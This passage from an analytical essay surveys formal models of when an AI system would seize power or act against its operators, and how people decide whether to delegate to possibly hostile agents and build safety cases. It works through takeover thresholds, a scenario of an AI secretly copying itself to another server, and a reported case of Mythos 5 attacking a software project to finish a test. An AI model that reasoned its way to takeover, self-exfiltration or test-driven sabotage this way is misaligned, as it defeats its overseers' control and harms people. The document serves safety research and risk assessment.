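Most of the agents in the earlier examples did harm because they held a false belief or overlooked an option. A system with accurate beliefs and a full list of options could still act against its operators if it wanted something they did not and its aims were stable enough to guide its actions. The best-known reason to expect this is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so systems with quite different aims might all try to get them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

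### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this idea using a Markov decision process in which every state has a reward. The power of a state is, roughly, the best long-run reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

In their toy example, an agent can settle in any of four places. One first step leads only to a place that can represent shutdown, and the other first steps lead to the remaining three. Suppose the places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so it heads for the place with a reward of 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown has the reward of 4 in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does best to avoid shutdown.

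Turner and colleagues give a precise meaning to the claim that "most" aims favour power. They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each choice. If one choice leaves open a copy of everything the other leads to, and more besides, it is at least as good for at least half of these functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised this share to three quarters for the toy example and showed that the tendency grows as the environment offers more such copies. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately is best for perhaps one in a million of these reward functions.

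The proof gives every rearrangement equal weight, but developers select for some aims and against others during training, so the resulting aims could come from the minority that do not favour power. The theorem also describes optimal policies, and real systems may fall well short of those. In the toy example, the agent considers only its long-run average, so it ignores anything it has to do on the way, even deceiving or attacking somebody to avoid shutdown.

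In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems are not enough to establish the case for catastrophe. Power can be useful to many systems without those systems pursuing it, or pursuing it so far that people permanently lose control. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

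### Comparing the best hostile option with the best cooperative one

Carlsmith accepts that writers on AI risk, Carlsmith included, have often been too vague about why a system would seize power just because power would be useful to it. For that to happen, the system must be able to make and carry out plans, consider a hostile one, and care about results far enough ahead for the power to be of use. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

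If these conditions hold, whether the system acts against its operators depends on whether its best hostile option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and escape abroad with $10 million. Her decision depends on her chance of getting away with it and on four other quantities. The values in this table are invented, and the last two columns show how changing one of them affects the threshold worked out below.

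| Quantity | For the employee | Value | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of success | $10 million and a life on the run | 100 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Dislike of failure | Arrest | −50 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Dislike of the path | Having to lie and steal | −5 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Satisfaction with cooperating | Her job and salary | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Suppose an AI system has these values and believes that a hostile attempt would succeed with probability *p*. The attempt looks better than cooperating when

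$$100p-50(1-p)-5>10$$

that is, when *p* exceeds 65/150, or about 0.43. Carlsmith's diagram attaches the path only to successful attempts, which would make the threshold 0.41. The formula here includes it either way, because a system that fails has usually done some of the lying or stealing already.

If *S* is the value of success, *F* the loss from failure, *I* the dislike of the path and *N* the satisfaction with cooperating, the threshold is

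$$p^*=\frac{F+I+N}{S+F}$$

Making failure worse raises the chance of success the system needs before it acts, but never to 1. Even if failure were worth −1,000, the system would act if it believed its chance of success was above 0.92. By contrast, if its dislike of the path were −90, the attempt would be worth no more than cooperating even if success were certain. A strong aversion to deceiving people could therefore restrain a system that had nothing to fear from them, which a threat could not do. Carlsmith also advises great caution about making failure worse for AI systems, for ethical and practical reasons.

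The threshold also depends on what the system expects if it cooperates. Suppose it expects its operators to delete it whatever it does, so that cooperating is worth −50, the same as failing. The threshold then falls to 5/150, and the system acts if its chance of success is above about 3 per cent.

### The system's belief and the true chance

The *p* in the formula is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, which falls if it suspects that the opportunity is a test. Suppose the operators have good security, so an attempt has a 0.1 chance of success, but the system believes the chance is 0.6. It goes ahead because it estimates the attempt is worth 35, although at the true chance the attempt is worth −40. The operators will probably stop it, but the system would not have made the attempt if it had known how good their security was.

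The opposite error makes a system look safer than it is. If an attempt would succeed seven times in ten but the system believes it would succeed only three times in ten, the system values the attempt at −10 and cooperates. An analyst might conclude that the system is content, even though it would turn hostile if it learned the true odds. Carlsmith's earlier *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sets such cases aside by assuming the system's estimate is reasonably accurate.

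### When a takeover would be easy

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover is about a system so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure would hardly affect its decision. Its objections to particular methods would also matter less, because it could probably find another method. The decision would then depend mainly on whether the system values control of the world more than the best outcome it can get by cooperating, as it would with many aims.

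For a weaker system, all the quantities in the table matter. Carlsmith thinks a very rapid jump in capabilities could plausibly, but not certainly, produce a system with such a lead. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could have helped people improve their defences. That protection depends on the weaker systems not siding with the stronger one. A system that needed an ally with different aims would have to share the gains. If it got half of them, success would be worth 50 and the threshold would rise to 0.65.

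### What four formal models allow the system to do and know

Other researchers have modelled parts of this comparison. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies a system that people might shut down. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats people and AI as players who each decide whether to attack. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines when a very powerful system would trade for what it wants and when it would steal it. A fourth, very simple model adds deals in which people promise to reward a system for good behaviour.

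| Model | What the system can do | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Saklakov | Take over, or keep working and risk shutdown | The risk of shutdown, the price of a takeover, and that a takeover will work |
| Salib and Goldstein | Attack people or ignore them | All the payoffs, but not what people are about to do |
| Thompson | Trade, steal everything or, in some versions, take a share | All the payoffs and how people will respond |
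| Deals | Comply or defy | Only probabilities: that defiance would work, that people would detect it and that they keep promises |

### A takeover that always works

In Saklakov's model, the system earns one unit of reward at each step. As long as people are in control, they shut it down with probability *q* at each step. The system values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. It can take over at a price of *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. Taking over is better when

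$$C<\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

The first term is the value of the rewards after a takeover, and the second is the value of continuing to work under human control. If γ is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, these are 99 and about 50.25, so the system takes over if the penalty for doing so is below 48.75. If people shut it down a tenth as often, this threshold falls to about 8. If γ is 0.5 and the risk of shutdown is 50 per cent, the system would not take over even without a penalty, because a takeover uses up one step's reward and the system gives little weight to later rewards.

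This result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover is certain to succeed. In Saklakov's version, the patient system facing a 1 per cent risk has an overwhelming reason to take over. If a failed takeover instead leads to immediate shutdown, and *C* is 1, the same system would need a chance of success above 51.25/99, or about 0.52, for takeover to be the better choice.

Saklakov also argues that peace cannot be stable if the system would lose nothing by taking over, because people who know this will shut it down first. The argument requires each side to know the other's incentives, and it gives people only two choices, trusting the system or trying to disable it.

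Saklakov's further claim that almost any misaligned system has a reason to take over is poorly supported. It rests on the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which guarantees its result for only half of the rearrangements and does not include a penalty for avoiding shutdown. In four of Saklakov's six numerical examples, the system does better by cooperating. The companion result, that an aligned system never takes over, follows from defining an aligned system as one for which the penalty is large enough to rule out takeover.

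### Attacking for fear of attack

Salib and Goldstein consider systems of roughly human ability, strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to be sure of winning. Under present law such a system is its developer's property. A developer would normally want to replace a system that shared 40 per cent of its goals with one that shared 80 per cent. Salib and Goldstein count shutting down or retraining the system as an attack, since either would stop it from pursuing its aims. In each cell of this table, the AI's payoff comes first:

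| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The result depends on whether a surprise attack gains the attacker more than peace would, and whether attacking is better than only defending. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the payoffs might be ordered differently, which would make it a different game.

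They doubt that threatening AI systems with legal penalties would help, because a system that already expects people to destroy it has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but the benefit is fragile. Suppose people exploit the AI but treat it well enough that obedience is worth 1,500 to it, which leaves 3,500 for themselves. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a successful one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would be possible. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 for it to obey, which would leave them less than 2,999, and they would do better by leaving it alone.

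Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides can then benefit from each exchange, and repeated trade can eventually be worth more than anything an attack could seize. Suppose trade is worth 100 a year to each side, and each side values each year's trade at 96 per cent of the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 100/0.04, or 2,500, to each side, which raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

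With these numbers, unlike before, each side's best choice depends on whether it expects the other to attack. A side that expects an attack is still better off attacking than staying peaceful and getting nothing. It stays peaceful only if it puts the chance of an attack below one third. If trade were worth 5,000 in total, it would stay peaceful as long as it put that chance below three quarters. More trade therefore makes peace less vulnerable to suspicion, but enough suspicion can still lead to an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could also help by giving both sides a shared expectation of peace.

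### Trade, theft and the value of the future

Thompson starts with a system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. The system buys the zinc if people can punish theft and punishing it harms them less than letting it go. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

Suppose first that the system is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival system. Stealing everything brings *S* once and then only *s* in each later period, because people leave. Taking a moderate share brings *T* every period. If the system values each period at δ times the previous one, it takes the moderate share when

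$$\delta(S-s)\ \ge\ S-T$$

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, it does so when δ is at least 0.5. The same condition applies if people cannot leave but would produce less after losing everything. The system then takes part of what people produce, as a ruler does through taxes, instead of ruining them.

Even a system with only one chance to steal might pay people for zinc they have not yet produced, since it cannot steal what does not exist. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the system and the system is impatient.

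This seems to contradict Saklakov's model, in which patience makes a system more dangerous. In both models, a patient system protects its future income. People threaten that income in Saklakov's model, because they might shut the system down, but they produce it in Thompson's. A real system could both depend on people and risk being shut down by them, so an analyst cannot predict from its patience alone whether it would act against them.

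Thompson's conclusion also depends on people remaining useful. Suppose the system could seize the mines and run them with machines for 70 per period. Then *s* would exceed *T*, and no amount of patience would make it leave people a share. Thompson replies that even a far more capable system may gain more by leaving mining to people and using its own resources for harder work. Salib and Goldstein use the same argument from comparative advantage. The argument is a good reason to expect trade to remain possible for a time, but it does not ensure that people could live on what they earned. Thompson's standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low, since heavy taxation and even slavery would meet it if people remained productive.

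### Deals with AI systems

In the deals model, a system wants something unusual that people could provide. They promise to provide it later if they can confirm that the system has behaved well. Without that promise, good behaviour does nothing for the system's aim, so the system has a reason to defy people whenever defiance has any chance of working.

Suppose defiance would succeed with probability 0.3, people would detect 90 per cent of failed attempts, and they would wrongly judge a well-behaved system to be defiant 5 per cent of the time. Let *t* be the probability the system assigns to people keeping their promise. If it complies, it gets what it wants with probability 0.95*t*. If it defies them, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × *t*, where the second term is the chance that it fails, escapes detection and still collects the reward. Complying is better when *t* exceeds about 0.34.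 If defiance would succeed with probability 0.9, *t* must exceed about 0.96.

The model's main result, that a more credible promise makes compliance more attractive, holds only if people can judge behaviour accurately. Suppose they wrongly accuse 60 per cent of well-behaved systems and miss 80 per cent of failed attempts at defiance. A complying system then gets its reward with probability 0.4*t*, while a defiant one gets what it wants with probability 0.3 + 0.56*t*, so making the promise more credible strengthens the case for defiance.

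The model also allows for a system that dislikes breaking agreements, perhaps because it has learned from human writing that people should keep them. A deal could then work even if the expected reward alone would not be enough. Only experiments can show how strong this effect is.

In terms of Carlsmith's comparison, a deal mainly raises the value of cooperating. A promised reward worth 60, which the system thinks it has a 0.5 chance of receiving, would raise that value from 10 to 40 and the threshold from 0.43 to 0.63.

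### Are the models too simple to be useful?

One objection is that most of these models assume long-term aims. Carlsmith agrees that many useful tasks are short and sees no strong commercial case for systems that plan without a time limit. But customers may want an agent that helps a company grow over five years, and training could produce longer-term aims by accident. A short-term aim can also be enough to lead to a smaller harmful act, as when Mythos 5 attacked a software project to complete a test. The objection therefore weakens predictions of a takeover more than predictions that a system will sometimes break rules.

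Thorstad doubts that developers will build systems that care so little about people. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would have no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up drug trials, it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence of what a system would do. In the AISI replay, Mythos 5 carried out its attack after recognising that it would harm a real person.

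Critics also object to reducing a system's many options to two. Comparing the best hostile option with the best cooperative one is harmless if the analyst has identified both correctly. Suppose an analyst considers only a full takeover, which the system gives a 0.3 chance of success. At those odds the attempt is worth −10 to the system, so the analyst predicts cooperation. But the system may also have thought of quietly copying itself to another server. If it gives this plan a 0.8 chance of success, and values success at 40, failure at −5 and the path at −1, the plan is worth 30 and beats cooperating. The two-player games also treat each side as a single player, though people rarely act as one and several AI systems might not either.

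The objection that the payoffs are invented is the hardest to answer. Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers in their game do not matter, only how they relate to one another. That is true of the prisoner's dilemma, but their example with 3,999 shows that a proposed remedy can depend on the exact numbers. Carlsmith's comparison is just as sensitive to the exact figures. If each of its four values can range from half to double the figure in the table, the threshold can range from 0.14 to 0.87.

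Defenders can reply that the models still show which quantities affect the choice and in which direction. Anywhere in those ranges, a system needs a better chance of success before it turns hostile if it gets more from cooperating or dislikes the path more. An analyst who trusted the ranges could also expect cooperation from a system that put its chance of success below 0.14 and hostility from one that put it above 0.87, but could not predict the choice of a system in between.

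## How do these models support decisions to deploy or delegate?

An analyst can model a person's decision about whether to rely on an AI system much as they would model the system's own decisions. For example, a database owner has to decide whether to let an agent clear tables unsupervised. The owner's uncertainty includes what kind of system the agent is.

### Values, accuracy and reach

People often delegate to somebody whose aims differ from theirs. Investors, for example, pay advisers fees they would rather avoid, because the advisers know more. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that it can also be sensible to delegate to an AI system whose aims differ from ours. In their account, the decision depends on the system's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach (the actions available to it and the problems it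 will face). The principal, the person deciding whether to delegate, is uncertain about all three.

They represent this uncertainty by letting each possible state describe the agent as well as the world. The principal has probabilities π over the states and a utility function *u*. In each state, the agent has its own beliefs and utilities, and *B*(*A*) is the option it would pick from a list *A*. The principal should delegate the choice when

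$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(B(A))\big]\ \ge\ \max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(a)\big]$$

The left side is what the principal expects from the agent's choice, and the right side is the best the principal can do alone.

In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so a principal choosing alone opens it. The agent learns one value that is not in the box before it decides. If it shared the principal's aims, it would open the box unless the remaining values were −5 and 3, and the principal would get 2.33 on average. But suppose the agent is equally likely to get a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 for opening the box. With the bonus it always opens the box, and with the penalty it opens it only after ruling out −5. The principal then gets 1.92 on average, slightly less than by choosing alone.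 The principal should still delegate if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the agent shares its aims exactly.

In another example, the agent and the principal have the same beliefs and aims and differ only in reach. The agent can encounter five kinds of box, but the principal can encounter only three of them. The two extra kinds are good ones, so delegating raises the average payoff from 0.67 to 1.9, and the principal would gain even after paying a fee of 1.2. If the extra boxes were bad enough, the principal would lose by delegating, even though their aims are identical.

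These figures are expected utilities. Herrmann and colleagues score an agent by adding its accepted losses to its missed gains and subtracting the gains it obtained. This counts each obtained gain twice, once as a gain obtained and once as a gain not missed. In one of their examples, the score favours an agent that would leave the principal about $2 worse off, on average, than doing nothing.

### Trusting a system with one kind of task

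Suppose the database owner knows only that nine in ten tables are unused, and nobody is available to ask. With the usual payoffs, deleting a table is worth −1 on average, so the owner would leave them all alone. The agent can read the code that uses the database. Reading it raises the probability that a table is unused to 0.995 for 80 per cent of the tables and lowers it to 0.52 for the rest.

The agent is also somewhat careless, counting a lost table as 50 points instead of 100. It therefore deletes any table whose probability of being unused exceeds 50/60, or about 0.83. This covers 80 per cent of the tables, and deleting each one is worth 9.45 points to the owner. Delegating is therefore worth an average of 7.56 points per table, compared with 0 if the owner acts alone.

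The agent's carelessness does no harm here, because no table has a probability between 0.83 and 0.91, the range in which the agent would delete a table and the owner would not. The agent would make the same choices if it counted a lost table as anything from 11 to nearly 2,000 points, so the owner doesn't need to know its aims precisely.

A second database has such old code that the agent correctly assigns every table a probability of 0.87. It deletes them all, and the owner loses 4.3 points per table. An owner who had to hand over both databases or neither should still delegate if fewer than 64 per cent of the tables were in the second. If the agent could also delete the storage volume, at a loss of 10,000 points, and did so once for every 1,000 tables, this would subtract 10 points per table. The owner should then not delegate even the first database.

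### Trusting a system with any task

Trusting an agent with every possible decision is far more demanding. If it has the principal's aims, a theorem that Herrmann and colleagues take from earlier work states that the principal should always delegate if and only if they "totally trust" the agent. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, the principal must expect that too:

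$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X\mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}(X)\ge t\big]\ \ge\ t$$

A principal can totally trust an agent that is uncertain of the truth. For example, a principal who starts at even odds on rain can totally trust an agent that gives rain a probability of 0.8 when it will rain and 0.1 when it will not.

When aims may differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter result for agents that are certain of their own beliefs and aims. For every pair of options, if the principal prefers one after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

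The condition is strict because "every decision" includes decisions that depend only on a disagreement. Suppose that in one situation the owner, knowing the agent's beliefs and aims, would keep a table and the agent would delete it. The decision could then be between two plans that differ only in whether they keep the table in that situation. The agent would choose the plan that deletes it, which the owner considers worse, so the owner can only lose by delegating.

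Such disagreements can be harmless if the principal delegates only one kind of decision. In another example, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely, while the agent gives it a probability of 0.6 whenever it will rain and 0.4 whenever it will not. The decision is whether to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows yet. At any price, delegating is at least as good as choosing alone. At a price of 0.5, for instance, delegating has an expected value of 0.25 and choosing alone has an expected value of 0. But at a price of 0.9, the agent refuses the bet even when its probability is 0.6, although a principal who heard that figure would know that rain was coming and buy the bet.

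These results assume that both parties maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if unlimited delegation is hard to justify for a transparent, rational agent, it must be harder to justify for an opaque one. This argument defends the negative result well but gives less support to the positive results, because an owner who delegates one kind of task relies on the agent behaving consistently within that kind of task.

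### An AI that may be hostile

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that wants either to help as much as possible or to do as much harm as possible. For example, a hospital is deciding which patients should have a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The hospital knows from its records what share of patients in each group need the treatment.

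The hospital can give the AI a further attribute of the patients, such as the timing of their irregular heartbeats. The AI knows how this attribute relates to need, but the hospital does not. The AI reports the probability of need among patients with and without the attribute, and the hospital treats each group whose reported probability is at least one half. A hostile AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the hospital's records.

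Suppose that the 40 per cent of patients with the attribute are exactly those who need the treatment. A helpful AI reports this, and the hospital gets 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody with the attribute needs the treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report matches the records. The hospital treats the 60 per cent without the attribute, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6 per patient.

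The hospital can protect itself by limiting how many patients the report affects. If 25 per cent of patients need the treatment and the attribute picks out 1 per cent of all patients, a hostile AI can cause at most that 1 per cent to get the wrong treatment. It cannot claim that half of the remaining 99 per cent need the treatment, because the records rule that out.

Let α be the probability that the AI is hostile. Suppose that in every group, either fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need the treatment. Fudenberg and Liang proved that a hostile AI could then do as much harm as a helpful one could do good. The hospital should therefore give the AI as much influence as a helpful one could use if α is below one half, and none if α is above one half.

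In more evenly divided groups, a hostile AI can direct treatment to the larger part of the group, as in the example, so the hospital has to be more cautious. When 40 per cent need the treatment, the best policy is:

| Share of patients the attribute picks out | Payoff if the AI is helpful | Payoff if it is hostile | Best when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
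| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The middle policy works because the patients without the attribute make up just over 80 per cent of the total. If half of them needed the treatment, more than 40 per cent of all patients would need it.

The hospital's prior beliefs matter because its records limit which lies a hostile AI can tell, and its estimate of α determines how much influence to allow. The hospital can sometimes use an AI that is more likely to be hostile than helpful, if it can choose attributes that might prove that a patient needs the treatment but could never prove that the patient doesn't. The patients a hostile AI picks out would then still have some chance of needing the treatment, so the AI could do less harm. If 30 per cent of patients need the treatment, the hospital should give the AI some influence as long as α is below about 0.71.

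The model assumes that when the AI is helpful, the attribute is as useful as it could be. This favours the AI, because even a helpful AI would have nothing to contribute if the attribute were useless. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems, which are probably more common, to future work.

### Should people average over the kinds of system or assume the worst?

The worst agent for the database owner would know which tables the company needs and delete only those. Since one table in ten is needed, this loses 10 points per table on average. If the owner gives this kind of agent a probability of *h* and otherwise expects the careless one, delegating the first database is worth

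$$7.56(1-h)-10h$$

An owner who averages over the two kinds delegates if *h* is below 0.43. An owner who assumes the worst never delegates if *h* is above zero, so a remote possibility can determine the decision, as it can under the worst-case rule for probabilities. When *h* is 0.01, this second owner gives up about 7.4 points per table by not delegating.

Averaging can hide how bad the worst outcome is. If the agent is hostile, it is hostile on every table, so a clearance of 1,000 tables would destroy all 100 that the company needs. Losing them together might bankrupt the company, which is much worse than losing 100 tables one at a time over many years. Adding up points table by table misses this difference, so the owner has to give bankruptcy its own utility.

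Averaging also requires an estimate of *h*. In a longer version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning from experience by repeatedly choosing whether to delegate and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method usually settled on the better choice. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It would also mislead an owner whose agent behaved well on small tasks and waited for a large one before misbehaving.

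The hospital's policy suggests a compromise, which is to limit what the worst kind of system could do and then average over the possible kinds within that limit. For example, the owner could let the agent delete 20 tables before a person checks the results, so a hostile agent could lose the company at most 2,000 points before anyone noticed. The checks take time, but the owner keeps most of the benefit if the agent is careless rather than hostile.

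### What is a safety case?

When regulators or customers have a stake in the decision, a developer has to set out its reasoning so that others can challenge it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulations now require AI developers to give their reasons for a release.

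*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments that a developer might make. An inability argument holds that the system cannot cause the harm. A control argument holds that the system could cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause the harm but will not. In a decision model, inability and control are claims about the system's options, and trustworthiness is mainly a claim about its aims. A developer who assumes the worst kind of system therefore needs an inability or control argument.

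A safety case, like a decision to delegate, is easier to make for one use than for all uses. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that general-purpose models have no defined operating domain, which is the set of conditions a system is meant to work in, and that their many possible uses make their risk intractable to evaluate. Self-driving cars have such domains, and the paper recommends defining them for other AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI agents often lack.

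### How confident should anyone be in the argument?

Suppose a claim *C* follows from several sub-claims *S*<sub>i</sub>. Barrett and colleagues compare two ways of calculating confidence in *C*. If the sub-claims are independent, their probabilities can be multiplied together. The other method adds up the doubts, which gives a lower limit however the doubts are related:

$$P(C)=\prod_i P(S_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(C)\ \ge\ 1-\sum_i\big(1-P(S_i)\big)$$

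If an argument about the database agent needs five assumptions and reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each, their overall confidence is 77 per cent by the first method and at least 75 per cent by the second. To be 99 per cent confident overall, they would need to be 99.8 per cent confident in each assumption. Barrett and colleagues found that in a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, 95 per cent confidence overall required 99.3 per cent in every part. They expect such figures to be very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future.

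Both methods assume that the sub-claims, taken together, are enough to establish the conclusion. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, include a separate probability for the rule ψ that leads from the premises to the conclusion. In the simplest case, where the premises fit the rule exactly, belief in the conclusion *q* is

$$P(q)\ \ge\ P(\psi)\,\prod_i P(p_i)$$

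If reviewers are 98 per cent confident in each of three premises but only 90 per cent confident that the premises imply safety, the formula from Nešić and colleagues gives a lower limit of about 85 per cent for confidence in safety. They designed it partly in response to a study of twelve earlier methods, some of which left belief in a conclusion high after a crucial premise turned out to be false. Under their formula, the lower limit falls to zero when that happens.

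A developer can gain confidence by supporting the same claim in two independent ways. Suppose reviewers are 77 per cent confident that the agent will choose well and 98 per cent confident that a backup would save the data if it did not. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both protections fail is 0.23 × 0.02, or about half a per cent. But PocketOS lost both its database and its volume-level backups through a single deletion, so reviewers should look for any one action or mistake that could defeat both protections.

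Confidence in a claim also differs from the risk the claim allows. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record, which shows how far to trust a forecast. Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in a safety case's claim that the chance of losing a needed table is at most one in 1,000 per clearance. If the claim is wrong, the chance might be one in ten. The overall chance could then be about 0.6 per cent, six times the stated limit, mostly because the claim might be wrong.

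Most of the probabilities in such calculations come from judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models in place of a panel of experts, so that others could repeat the process. They still found the numbers hard to justify, but the attempt helped show where a safety case needed work. They recommend having outsiders look for flaws, because developers tend to be biased towards confirming that their system is safe.

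### When is a simplified model good enough?

Decision models simplify, so a safety case that includes one contains statements that are not strictly true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call these "felicitous falsehoods" and recommend checking whether each is true enough for the decision. The model of the careless agent would pass this check for the first database, because quite different aims would lead to the same deletions.

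They tried their approach on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent for its products and must consider whether the agent might be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. A safety case for the underlying model would help the company, but model developers do not currently make these available. Such a customer has little evidence about the agent's aims and would be wise to rely mainly on its own controls. The team also designed tests of whether the decision maker understands the argument, but had not yet tried them on anyone.

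### The York proposal for causal models

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), by engineers at York, proposes basing more of the safety argument on causal models of the system and its environment. These would allow more rigorous claims that a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* describes models of this type. They cover conditions inside and around the system, combine fixed rules with probabilities, and take a form that a computer can check.

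For the database agent, one rule might be that the company loses data when the agent deletes a table, somebody needs that table, and no working backup exists. Engineers could trace each condition back to its causes, such as somebody switching off logging. While the agent runs, a monitor could use the same model to check that logging is still on and the backup still works, and withdraw the agent's permissions if either check fails.

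Unlike a decision model, such a model lets an engineer trace a hazard without first establishing what the agent wants. However, the published examples come from autonomous driving, and an agent that can type any command can affect its surroundings in far more ways. The model can show that the requirements block every modelled route to a loss, but *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that a model leaves out.

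### Checking the assumptions of a decision model

A safety case that predicts a system's choices from a decision model usually depends on some or all of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of options is complete | Software limits the agent to a few fixed commands; outside testers find no other route; new kinds of action are rare in realistic runs | The agent does something that is not on the list, such as deleting the storage volume |
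| The system's beliefs are correct | About 99 in 100 of the tables it rates at 0.99 are unused, in the environment where it will work | It stays just as confident after somebody switches off logging |
| The analyst knows its aims | Its choices change as predicted when the stakes change, including on new kinds of task and when it does not suspect a test | It behaves differently when it suspects a test, or accepts harms that the supposed aims would rule out |
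| Its choices are close to optimal | It does nearly as well as possible on tasks where the analyst knows the best option | Rewording the task reverses its choice, or it ignores a better option that it has already identified |
| The parties share the same knowledge | The owner, the testers and the agent give matching accounts of its permissions, the backups and whether the setting is real | A test that everyone thought was offline turns out to have internet access |

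However many ordinary runs a system completes, the model's list of its options may still be incomplete, and a single unexpected action would prove that it is. Evidence about the system's aims is especially hard to interpret, because different combinations of aims and beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

How much each assumption matters depends on the argument. A claim that the database agent can be trusted to choose well requires all the first four assumptions, and also the fifth if the agent's choice depends on what it thinks the owner knows. If the argument rests on a separate backup instead, reviewers can focus on checking that the backup works and that none of the agent's commands can reach it.
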